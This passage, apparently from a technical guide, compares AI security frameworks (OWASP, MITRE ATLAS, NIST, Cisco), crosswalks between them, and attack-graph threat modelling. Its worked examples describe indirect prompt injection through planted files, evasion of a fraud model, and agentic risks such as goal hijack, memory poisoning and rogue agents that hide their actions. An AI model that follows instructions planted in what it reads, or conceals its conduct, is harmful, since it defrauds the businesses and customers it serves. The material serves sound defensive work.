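| Incidents have other labels | Many injections filed under their consequences | A second reading of a sample of incidents that looks for the first cause |

Laboratory tests can't separate these explanations, because they measure what happens when somebody attacks, not how often attacks occur. The share of applications with a flaw would not help much either. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* used that measure for its list of web application risks, counting the applications in a data set that had at least one flaw of a given type. Unlike a raw count of incidents, this measure has a denominator. But nearly every application that reads untrusted text is open to prompt injection to some degree, so the share would be close to 100% whichever explanation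 is right. A more useful figure would be the number of successful attacks per exposed application per year.

Two lists of incidents from separate sources could be used to estimate roughly how many incidents both miss. If one has 40 injections, the other has 30 and six appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together the lists contain 64 different incidents, so about 136 would be on neither. The method assumes that getting onto one list doesn't affect the chance of getting onto the other. If both lists rely on the same news stories, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

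The available evidence gives the defence explanation only limited support. Attention to a flaw can raise its count as well as lower it. When broken authentication moved up the 2013 list for web applications, OWASP thought the likely reason was that people were looking harder for it. The 2026 data come partly from vulnerability databases, where more searching should mean more entries. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, defences inside the model probably don't explain the low count. Limits on what a manipulated model can do are a more plausible explanation, because an injection that achieves nothing seldom becomes an incident. The comparison of similar applications would have to record which kind of defence each one has.

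Until somebody collects such evidence, prompt injection's first-place ranking rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. That judgement may well be right, since Vassilev and colleagues found models highly vulnerable to direct injection, and a successful attack can do more harm as applications gain tools. But the low count does not itself support the ranking, because a rare attack would also produce a low count.

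Misinformation is the opposite case. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh, up from ninth. Invicti suggests that voters still think of a person believing a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas that answer may now trigger a tool call or end up in a program.

The choice of databases probably also contributed to the gap. A database of AI harms will contain many false answers because anybody who checks an answer can see that it is wrong, while an injection may leave no visible sign. Misinformation also needs no attacker, so security staff may have ranked it low because they consider it somebody else's job. If so, the gap reflects a disagreement about what the list is for as well as a mistake about frequency.

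### Components and actors

The 2026 edition covers models that serve as components of an application. Once a model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems, OWASP covers the risks in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The assistant that reads suppliers' files is a component as long as it answers questions and an employee makes the payment. If the company lets it pay invoices itself, it becomes an actor, and the same false file can cause a payment before anyone reads the answer.

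The boundary is not always clear. Excessive agency, third on the component list, largely concerns models with tools, which are actors by OWASP's definition. The three features also don't always occur together. A chatbot, for example, may remember past conversations but have no tools. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary and that OWASP advises reading both lists. The boundary is useful for dividing the subject between two documents, but not for deciding which one a team can ignore.

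*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agentic list in December 2025 and named a case for six of its ten entries.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Named case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak, a data leak through an AI assistant |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
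| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials that reach far beyond its task | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or service that the agent connects to while running is compromised | An exploit of GitHub's MCP connection |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Crafted text leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
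| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own | Replit, a coding platform |

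Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical. The cases they name support this for six entries, but a single case doesn't show how common a problem is. They describe a list shaped by hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, in which incidents have no numerical weight. The reviewers included Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy, so agreement between the two frameworks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

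Some entries can also be read in more than one way. Sotiropoulos and colleagues count agents that misbehave on their own as rogue agents (ASI10), while Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious. A team that adopts the second reading may look only for intruders.

The agentic list also introduces a principle of least agency, which Aikido, another security vendor, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because an agent that may only issue refunds of up to £50 can still lose £50,000 overnight if it can issue 1,000 of them without approval.

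Neither list is much help to a bank whose model only scores loan applications. OWASP has a separate Machine Learning Security Top 10 for conventional systems, but still marks it as a draft that changes frequently. A team with such a system would do better to start from OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide that covers evasion, poisoning and model theft. The guide groups attacks by whether they come through inputs, occur during development or target the running system, so it is closer to a system description than to a ranked list of failures.

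### Staying safe when somebody fools the model

The project's leaders advise developers to build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that this moves the problem to a layer that security teams can control. A database can refuse a request from the wrong account every time, even though the model's response to a new input is uncertain.

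Restricting what an agent's credential can open can reduce harm more than improving the filter. If each injection has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts is about 99% likely to succeed at least once. A filter that halves the chance per attempt lowers this only to about 92%. If the credential opens 100,000 customer records, one success may expose them all. If it opens only the current customer's record, each success exposes one record, so the 500 attempts would expose about five on average, even without the better filter. However, code outside the model has to determine who the current customer is. If the model supplies the customer number, an attacker can get it to supply a different one.

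The principle is harder to apply when the agent needs the power that the attacker wants to use. An email assistant has to read private messages and send new ones. An attacker who fools it can make it forward a private message to a stranger without exceeding its permissions. The developer could restrict it to known contacts, but then it couldn't reply to a new customer. Human approval helps only if the approver can tell that something is wrong, and ASI09 exists because agents can be very persuasive.

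Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize accepts the principle but expects people to misapply it by adding more and more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh on each run. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt, which may mean giving an agent more power to repair itself. He is right about advance approval, but his argument doesn't apply to limits on what an agent can affect. An agent can't delete records through a database account that lacks delete permission, however unexpectedly it behaves. Fast detection works well for harm that a team can reverse, such as a change to a backed-up file, but it helps much less with a leaked document, which nobody can recall.

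According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders believe they can now support the principle with evidence. The incident data support part of it, because they suggest that much of the damage happens where agents have power to act. But they don't show how much damage the limits prevent. Measuring that would require comparing similar agents with tight and loose permissions, or restricting some agents and counting incidents before and after.

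In some systems, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and face checks, the model accepting the wrong input is itself the failure. The surrounding system can add a second check, such as calling the customer before a large payment, but calling about every payment would make the model largely unnecessary. Making the model harder to fool is therefore still a large part of securing these systems. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of systems that give advice no program can check. For example, a program can look up an account number in a register, but it has no equivalent way to check a summary of a legal dispute.

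## Linking entries from different frameworks

A team that models threats to the assistant with the suppliers' files ends up with a trust boundary, a few ATLAS techniques, a success rate from a test and one or two OWASP categories. The team still has to work out how these entries relate, because a defence against one may do nothing about another.

There are three main ways to combine entries from different frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. A merged taxonomy replaces the separate lists with a new one. An attack graph can keep the original entries but give each kind its own role in a diagram of the attack.

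### Crosswalks

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and documents from NIST and the standards body ISO. A control is a safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find controls for a particular risk and to look for gaps in coverage.

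In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme Junior, the project's founder, describes an earlier version of the project with 41 vulnerabilities: ten from the list for language-model applications, ten from the agentic list and 21 from a list of data security risks. Each of its 67 mapping files paired one list with one framework and showed which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. Users could select the frameworks their company follows and see which risks had no control.

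Some of the linked entries are not controls. The ATLAS files list attack techniques, the EU AI Act files list legal duties, and other files list test cases or root causes from CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. An engineer may want all of these, but counting the filled cells in a table of links would mean counting an attack, a duty and a test as the same kind of protection.

The problem is clearer in a much smaller crosswalk in *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), which matches seven ATLAS entries about language models with four entries from OWASP's 2023–24 list. Some pairs are uncontroversial, such as prompt injection with prompt injection. But *ThreMoLIA* also pairs LLM Meta Prompt Extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reveal its system prompt, with insecure output handling, which concerns what an application does with the model's output. The pairing might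 mean that careless handling lets the prompt leak, or that a leaked prompt is one example of bad output. Readers can't tell which is meant because the table has only one kind of link.

Some entries have no counterpart in the other framework. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". The case studies under-represented some OWASP categories, and some vulnerabilities were specific to one type of input or output. OWASP's categories also did not capture attackers' preparation. More careful matching probably won't close this last gap. An attacker who trains a substitute model on their own computer has not yet caused a failure in the victim's application, so a list of application failures has no natural place for that step.

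### A merged taxonomy

Cisco, which sells security products, built a single taxonomy instead. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* sets out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in one numbered hierarchy. Procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, are the level below subtechniques, but Cisco doesn't try to list them because they change too quickly. The taxonomy covers harmful content as well as attacks, and 25 of the subtechniques are types of content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice.

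With a shared vocabulary, a company can record an incident once instead of looking it up in three catalogues. Testers can also plan tests of combinations, such as whether each jailbreak method can produce each type of harmful content.

The hierarchy puts every technique under one objective, but Cisco acknowledges that many techniques serve several. In its example, multi-agent prompt injection is listed under goal hijacking but can also enable data theft and privilege escalation. Detection evasion is listed under supply chain compromise, although it helps with nearly every other objective. A team that tests only the techniques listed under its main concern would miss relevant techniques listed elsewhere. ATLAS avoids this problem by storing the links between techniques and tactics separately.

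The merged list still mixes levels of abstraction. Cisco defines an objective as what the attacker wants to accomplish. Surveillance fits that definition, but jailbreaking is usually a method, and "multi-modal / cross-modal risks" describes a kind of input.

A single taxonomy also has to adopt one classification where the older frameworks disagree. Cisco lists knowledge base poisoning as a form of training data poisoning. If that includes files planted in a retrieval store, as the name suggests, a team using Cisco's taxonomy to investigate the false account number would look in the training data. NIST classifies the same attack as indirect prompt injection.

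Cisco compares its framework with the others on seven dimensions and gives itself "Yes" on all of them. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP get one "Yes" each. One of the dimensions is "unified integration", which is what Cisco set out to build. Cisco also gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for tool-using agents three months earlier. The comparison shows what Cisco wanted to cover, but it is weak evidence that its framework covers these areas better than the others do.

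### Four kinds of link

Crosswalks often merge at least four different relations between entries:

| Link | Meaning | Example | What follows for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is an instance of B | A is a narrower case of B | Indirect prompt injection is an instance of prompt injection | A defence against every form of B covers A, but a defence against A leaves the rest of B |
| A enables B | A makes a later step possible | Uploading a file to the store enables indirect prompt injection | Stopping A stops B only if the attacker has no other way to reach B |
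| A results in B | A causes the harm B | Paying a false account results in a loss of money | Stopping A prevents B only if nothing else causes it |
| A is mitigated by B | The control B makes A less likely or less harmful | Excessive agency is mitigated by narrower permissions | The size of the effect needs a test |

The first two are easy to confuse. If a crosswalk links "upload to the store" with "prompt injection", an analyst who reads the link as "is an instance of" may wrongly conclude that a general defence against prompt injection also protects the store. A filter inside the model does not stop the upload, and the planted file may contain no instructions for the filter to detect.

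Even careful data files can link two entries without stating how they are related. MITRE labels the links between its own techniques and tactics, but the field in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) that points to ATT&CK has no label. The technique Search Open Technical Databases and two of its three sub-techniques, on pre-print repositories and technical blogs, all point to the same ATT&CK technique, T1596. The three can't all be equivalent to T1596, because a sub-technique is narrower than its parent. "Is an instance of" or "is related to" seems more likely, but software can't determine this from the file. Software that assumes equivalence will treat a search of blogs and a search of pre-prints as the same action.

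Guilherme Junior's incident data are more precise because they record, for each of 50 incidents, the MAESTRO layer where the attack began, the layers it spread through, where the harm appeared and where detection failed. An analyst can therefore search for attacks that began in the data layer and did harm through an agent's tools. With only a set of layer tags for each incident, the same search would return every incident that involved both layers, including those that went the other way.

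### How joined tables overstate coverage

The most serious mistakes come from joining two tables. Suppose that one table links sensitive information disclosure, an OWASP failure, to two ATLAS techniques:

- T1, LLM Data Leakage: a user gets the model to reveal confidential material in its answers.
- T2, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation: an attacker gets the agent to send the material out with one of its tools.

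A second table links T1 to a control, a filter that scans answers before the user sees them. The table lists no control for T2. Joining the tables produces a row that links disclosure to the filter through T1, so a dashboard shows disclosure as covered. But the filter doesn't scan the emails that the agent sends, so an attacker can still use T2.

The dashboard counts a failure as covered if *at least one* linked technique has a control. To justify that claim from the techniques alone, *every* linked technique would need one. The two rules can give very different results. If a failure has k linked techniques, and each has an effective control with probability p, independently of the others, then

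share reported as covered = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

share with every technique controlled = pᵏ

Suppose a company stops each technique independently with probability p = 0.5. If a failure is linked to one technique, the chance of stopping at least one linked technique and the chance of stopping all of them are both 50%. With four linked techniques, the first rises to about 94% and the second falls to about 6%. Adding correct links to the crosswalk would therefore make the company look better protected by the first measure, although its defences had not changed. Real controls are rarely independent, since one filter may stop several techniques, and this usually brings the two figures closer together.

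Requiring a control for every technique can also make a system look less protected than it is. If the agent has no access to confidential files, neither T1 nor T2 can reveal them. A table organised by technique may still show two gaps, because the access restriction applies to the whole system rather than to either technique. A team that trusted the table might spend money on filters it doesn't need.

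Gap reports from crosswalk tools need similar care. An empty cell is a good reason to investigate, but a filled one shows only that a framework contains a relevant control. The company may not have applied that control to this system, or the control may block one route and leave another open. Guilherme Junior's web application partly addresses this by letting users upload results from testing tools, but those results cover only the attacks that somebody tested.

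### Building a graph from several levels

An attack graph can avoid both mistakes because it shows how the parts of an attack depend on one another. For the false account number, a team could build one in five steps:

1. **List the inputs that the attacker can reach.** These come from the system description. A supplier can upload files to the store but cannot edit the system prompt or the company's register of account numbers.
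2. **Turn techniques into steps.** The team notes what each step needs and what it produces. An upload needs a supplier's login and produces a planted file in the store.
3. **Attach a formal objective to each step that depends on a model's behaviour.** The search has to return the planted file, and the language model has to repeat the false number. Each objective carries the attacker's limits, such as one file of at most L words. The upload needs no such formula, because ordinary code accepts or rejects the file.
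4. **Add application failures as conditions.** The false answer costs the company money only if nothing compares the number with the register before payment.
5. **End each harm in an affected asset.** Here the asset is the company's money. If a path reaches no asset, either it does no harm or the team has left something off its list of assets.

The result can be written as a table before anyone draws it:

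| Step | Needs | Produces | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | A supplier's login; a store that accepts suppliers' files | A planted file in the store | ATLAS technique |
| Retrieval | The planted file; a question about payment | The false number next to the question | Objective for the search |
| Answer | The false number next to the question | A false answer | Objective for the language model |
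| Payment | The false answer; no check against the register | A loss of money | OWASP failure and the company's list of assets |

To find out whether the loss is possible, the team starts with the set C₀ of conditions that hold at the outset, such as the supplier's login and the missing check. It then adds whatever the attacker can produce from them:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {everything that step s produces, for each s whose needs are all in Cᵢ}

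The set is complete when a round adds nothing new. If the set contains the loss of money, the attack can succeed. To test a control, the team removes the step or condition that the control blocks and repeats the calculation.

If the assistant also reads incoming email, an attacker can put the false number next to the question by uploading a file or sending an email. If the company blocks suppliers' uploads, the attacker can still use email, so the loss stays in the set. A joined table might show the problem as covered because uploads have a control. If the company instead compares every number with the register, both routes fail at the last step, provided the attacker can't alter the register.

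In this graph, "enables" and "results in" become arrows, and "is mitigated by" attaches a control to a step or a condition. "Is an instance of" only links a step to the catalogue entry that describes it, and isn't part of the attack. A team can still look up "prompt injection" in ATLAS and OWASP without assuming that everything under that heading belongs in the graph.

OWASP's entries need sorting first, because only the design faults, such as excessive agency and improper output handling, are conditions for the fourth step. Prompt injection belongs with the techniques. Sensitive information disclosure goes near the end of a path, next to the data it affects. The supply chain entry helps with the first step, when the team asks who can change what.

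Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose a fairly similar procedure, in which a team draws a data-flow diagram, identifies threats using ATLAS, the OWASP list or STRIDE, describes them with ATLAS tactics and then looks up ATLAS's mitigations. The resulting list of threats and mitigations doesn't show how one threat depends on another. The researchers want a language model to draft the list, partly to save experts' time, and to redo it when somebody adds a component. In an early trial, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo prompted the user to choose between frameworks such as OWASP and ATLAS, so the user still had to decide how to combine them.

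Jedrzejewski and colleagues also report that no agreed benchmark exists for judging a threat model. The case for graphs therefore rests mainly on reasoning from examples like the one above, rather than on experiments showing that teams with graphs find more threats or suffer fewer losses. Building a graph also takes longer than looking up an entry in a crosswalk, and a path missing from the graph can make a control look more effective than it is. A sensible compromise is to use crosswalks to collect possible threats and draw graphs only for harms that would be expensive or hard to reverse.

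The calculation also treats every step as either possible or impossible. That is reasonable for a login check but crude for a model that repeats the false number one time in twenty. The objectives from the third step can supply success rates for such cases.

### Links that go out of date

Frameworks change separately, so a link that was correct when somebody wrote it can be wrong a year later. For example, LLM03 meant supply chain in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, but it means excessive agency in the 2026 list, where supply chain has become LLM04 (OWASP, 2026). If a company's spreadsheet links LLM03 to a control that checks the digital signatures of downloaded models, anyone who reads it with the new list will think that signature checks limit what an agent can do.

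The crosswalk by Jedrzejewski and colleagues has aged in the same way. It uses four OWASP codes, and in the 2026 list only LLM01, prompt injection, still has its old meaning:

| Code | Meaning in their crosswalk | Meaning in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Unbounded consumption |
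| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | Misinformation |

Both entries in the link between LLM Plugin Compromise and LLM07 are now out of date. MITRE has renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

The change in ATT&CK is harder to notice because MITRE reused an identifier when it split the Defense Evasion tactic in two in version 19, in April 2026. According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from the security software maker Elastic, the old identifier, TA0005, now refers to Stealth, which covers avoiding detection. Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or breaking defences, has the new identifier TA0112.

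The Defense Evasion tactic in the July 2026 ATLAS file still links to TA0005. The link works, but TA0005 is now called Stealth and has a narrower meaning. No ATLAS tactic links to TA0112. The mismatch may matter little, because MITRE describes the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is close to Stealth. It would matter more for a technique that switches a detector off. Version 20 of ATT&CK probably keeps the split, since MITRE describes that version's main change as broader coverage of recent attacks.

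A link between entries can become wrong without producing an error. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a vendor's guide to the change, warns that detection rules citing TA0005 will still match, but against fewer behaviours than before. Suppose a company has a rule that raises an alarm when somebody disables its antivirus software, and has filed it under TA0005. After the update, the alarm will still work, but a coverage report may credit the rule to Stealth, where it doesn't belong, and show nothing under Defense Impairment.

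Identifiers can even conflict within one document. In Cisco's report, AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix. The objective OB-005 is system manipulation in the main text but persistence in the appendix. A team that copied codes from both parts would end up with wrong links.

Most of these errors are easy to prevent. For each link, a team can record the type of link, the edition of both frameworks, the date of the last check, and each entry's name and code. Software can then list every code whose name has changed in a new edition, which would include both LLM03 and TA0005. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each ATT&CK release, including the replacements for withdrawn entries.

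Comparing names won't catch a change of scope. Improper output handling, for example, kept its name when OWASP widened it to cover code written by AI assistants. A company whose only control cleans up text before it reaches a web browser could keep its old link and pass the automatic check, yet have no protection against the newly added risks. Somebody has to read the revised description and decide whether the control still fits.

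## A worked threat model that combines the levels

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to settle household claims. Customers upload photographs, receipts and repair bills through a website. Software extracts the text and puts it in a retrieval store, which also holds the insurer's rules on how much to pay for each kind of damage. An agent reads each claim, searches the store and recommends a settlement. A separate model then gives the claim a fraud score. Claims that score above a threshold go to an investigator. For the rest, the agent calls a tool that releases the payment. The insurer and its figures are fictional.

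### Assets, boundaries and attacker

The asset most obviously at risk is the money the payment tool can release. The insurer would also want to protect its customers' bank details, the fraud threshold (which would help a dishonest claimant) and the record of past claims, which it may use to retrain the fraud model. This example follows only the money, but a full threat model would repeat the exercise for the other assets.

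Data crosses a trust boundary in four places:

1. A customer's file enters the store.
2. A passage from the store reaches the agent, next to the developer's instructions.
3. The agent passes details of the claim to the fraud model.
4. The agent's recommendation reaches the payment tool.

The third boundary is easy to leave off a diagram because the insurer runs the software on both sides of it. But suppose the fraud model resembles the linear score described earlier, which uses the amount claimed, the length of the policy and the delay in reporting. The length of the policy comes from the insurer's records, but the agent reads the amount and the delay from the customer's files. A customer who fools the agent can therefore also influence the fraud score.

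The attacker is a policyholder who wants £5,000 for damage that never happened. They have an ordinary login, can upload files, and learn whether the insurer has paid, refused or referred a claim. They can't see the fraud score, change either model or edit the insurer's rules. MITRE counts using the insurer's service in this way as model access, because the AI Model Access tactic includes indirect access through a product that uses AI. The attacker may also prepare by reading published work on the weaknesses of similar models, a technique listed in ATLAS as Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis. The insurer can't see or prevent this, so it is safest to assume that the attacker has done it.

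The attacker's repair bill includes a paragraph that imitates the insurer's rules, with an instruction to settle claims of this kind at £5,000.

### From upload to payment

The table follows the graph method, in which each step produces something that the next one needs.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Formal objective | OWASP entry | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None, since ordinary code accepts the file | None, since customers need to upload files | Limit the number of claims per customer |
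| Retrieval | RAG Poisoning | Maximise Pr[d ∈ R(q, S ∪ {d})] | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Search customers' files separately from the insurer's rules |
| Recommendation | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form | Maximise Pr[M(d) = £5,000] | Prompt injection | Filter files, or train the agent to ignore instructions in them |
| Fraud score | Evasion | Find x in X with f(x) < t | No close match | Take details from the insurer's own records where possible |
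| Payment | AI Agent Tool Invocation | None, since ordinary code releases the money | Excessive agency | Release money only after the repair firm confirms the bill |

Here d is the attacker's document, of at most L words, S is the store, and R returns the passages that best match the agent's query q. M(d) is the settlement the agent recommends after reading d. The fraud model f scores the claim's details x, t is the threshold, and X contains every set of details the attacker can bring about.

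The OWASP GenAI Security Project maps its 2026 entries to ATLAS and NIST, which makes the middle columns quicker to fill in. The team still has to work out the order of the steps from the system itself. The fraud row has no OWASP entry because the fraud model is a conventional classifier, so a team that worked only from the OWASP list could easily leave the row out.

A single document has to meet all three objectives, and changes that help with one can hinder another. Repeating the words of a likely query helps the search find the file, but may leave less room for a persuasive instruction. A settlement of £5,000 is worth more to the attacker than one of £3,000, but is more likely to push the fraud score over the threshold. Measuring the success rate of each step with the document that best suits that step would therefore exaggerate the danger of the whole path.

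The last step may leave little trace. MITRE notes in its description of the Impact tactic that business processes can look fine even when altered to benefit the attacker. The insurer's records would show a claim with a repair bill, a fraud score below the threshold and a payment that matched the recommendation.

### One path in numbers

The graph shows that the attack is possible. To compare controls, the team also needs to know how likely each step is. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that everything above it has already happened:

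| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The search returns the attacker's document | 0.8 |
| The agent follows the instruction in it | 0.05 |
| The fraud score stays below the threshold | 0.5 |
| The tool releases the payment unchecked | 0.5 |

The upload has no row because any customer can do it. The last figure assumes that employees inspect a random half of payments and that an inspection always reveals the fraud. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

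p = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01

This multiplication works even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The figure for the fraud score, for instance, has to come from claims in which a file has fooled the agent. The pass rate for ordinary claims wouldn't account for the false details that the agent may have given the fraud model.

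As with repeated prompt injections, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

The insurer considers two controls. Training the agent better would halve the probability that it complies, from 0.05 to 0.025. A payment check, in which the repair firm confirms every bill through a separate channel, would cut the last probability from 0.5 to 0.02. The remaining 2% might be cases where the repair firm is part of the fraud.

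| Control | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance | Average loss from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% | 69 | £5,000 |
| Halve the agent's compliance | 0.5% | 39% | 139 | £2,500 |
| Payment check | 0.04% | 4% | 1,733 | £200 |

The payment check does better than the training because it divides the probability of its step by 25, while the training divides the probability of its step by two. Cutting the agent's compliance to 0.2% would work equally well, since a step's position in the path doesn't affect the calculation, but nobody knows how to do that. If the payment check let through one false bill in four, it would do no better than the training.

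Its position matters because other paths also end there. A customer could upload a forged bill with no hidden instruction, and the agent might believe it. Training the agent to ignore such instructions would not prevent this, but a call to the repair firm could expose the forgery. Recent guidance favours controls of this kind. In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which it said would extend its guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement".

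If the insurer handles 10,000 honest claims a year and each confirmation costs £3, the payment check costs £30,000 a year. It saves an average of £48 per attempted attack, so it pays for itself only if there are at least 625 attempts a year, leaving aside any other fraud it prevents. The insurer cannot estimate the number of attempts from the four probabilities. It could confirm only bills above a certain amount, but the attacker could then claim less. If a claim for £3,000 stayed below the fraud threshold 90% of the time and the other probabilities were unchanged, it would bring the attacker an average of £54 per attempt, compared with £50 for a claim of £5,000. The attacker might therefore prefer smaller claims even before the insurer changed anything.

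### When attempts depend on one another

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Uploading the same document 100 times doesn't give an attacker 100 independent attempts, because the search will probably treat every copy alike and the fraud model will give identical claims identical scores. If the attempts are perfectly correlated, they either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

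The average loss is still £5,000, but it now consists of a 1% chance of losing £500,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. An insurer that monitored its payments would presumably notice long before the hundredth payment, so correlation makes detection after the first loss more valuable.

Real attempts are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent's model is susceptible to the attacker's wording. If it is, the agent follows the instruction 25% of the time, and otherwise it never does. Average compliance is still 5%, and the average chance of success per attempt is still 1%. But if the model is susceptible, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and at least one of 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore about 20%.

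In this version, the effect of "halving compliance" depends on how the insurer does it. Training that halves the chance that the model is susceptible lowers the overall figure from 20% to 10%. A filter that catches half of the malicious files at random lowers it only to about 18%, because an attacker with a wording that works can try again. A test that tried many wordings once each would not distinguish the two. The payment check still lowers the figure to about 4%.

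Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from refusals may write better documents over time. If the chance per attempt doubles to 2% after the first 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to 78%. Or suppose that exactly one of 100 wordings works, and the attacker tries each once. Each attempt on its own has a 1% chance, but the attacker is certain to succeed. A 1% chance per attempt is therefore compatible with any chance from 1% to 100% of at least one success in 100 attempts.

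For this reason the insurer should test repeated attempts as well as single ones. It can also limit the number of attempts. With ten independent attempts instead of 100, the chance of success falls to about 10%, without any change to the models. However, the limit has to apply to people, not just accounts, or the attacker will open more accounts.

### Why published scores don't fit into the calculation

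A team without test results might be tempted to take its probabilities from published scores. The obvious candidates measure different things:

| Score | What it measures | Why it isn't a probability for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS maturity | The evidence that a technique has worked | One success anywhere can be enough, whatever the insurer's defences |
| OWASP rank | Votes by practitioners, combined with incident data | It gives only an order, and for applications in general |
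| Laboratory success rate | How often an attack worked in a particular test | It holds for the model, attacker, defences and definition of success in that test |

Suppose a team assigned a probability of 0.9 to every technique that MITRE rates as Realized, and all four steps had that rating. The chance per attempt would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, instead of 1%. It would stay at 66% after the insurer introduced the payment check, because the rating is based on evidence that criminals have misused other companies' agents, and the insurer's controls don't change that evidence.

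An OWASP rank doesn't convert naturally into a probability. Prompt injection ranks first and excessive agency third, but in the example the control on excessive agency reduces the risk far more. The incident data behind the ranking don't give a probability either, because estimating how often attacks succeed also requires knowing how many failed, and an incident database will contain few failed attacks.

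A laboratory success rate is the right kind of number, but the team has to find out which conditional probability it corresponds to. If researchers place an instruction directly in the agent's input, they measure compliance after retrieval, which is 0.05 in the example. If they upload a file and let the search run, their result also includes the chance of retrieval and would be about 0.04. A team that entered 0.04 as the agent's compliance and then multiplied by 0.8 would count retrieval twice and underestimate the risk by a fifth.

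An attack's form can also affect whether it succeeds. Shapira and colleagues collected success rates from papers on attacks against machine learning, and found higher rates for digital attacks than for physical ones in every domain where they could compare them. The claims assistant accepts both text files and photographs of paper documents. An instruction that works as typed text may fail after the attacker prints it, photographs the page and relies on the insurer's software to read the image. A photographed instruction may also work where typed text fails, if the insurer's filter inspects text files but not photographs.

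The best source is therefore a test on the assistant itself, though even a large test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the insurer tries 200 malicious files that the search has returned, and the assistant follows the instructions in ten of them. The estimated compliance rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. With the other three probabilities held fixed, the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 independent attempts is between 39% and 84%. Halving the compliance rate gives a range of 22% to 60%, and the payment check gives 2% to 7%.

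The ranges for the two controls don't overlap, so the insurer can be fairly confident about which control is better even though it knows the size of the risk only roughly. That conclusion depends on the payment check's estimated failure rate, which also needs testing. If the check stops all 20 false bills in a test, its true failure rate could still be well above 2%. The insurer would need about 150 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 2%.

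### Scoring a particular deployment with FRAME

Published research can still help a team decide what to test first. FRAME, which Shapira and colleagues released in August 2025, adjusts published success rates to a particular system and attacker. It is for owners who know their system well but aren't experts in adversarial machine learning.

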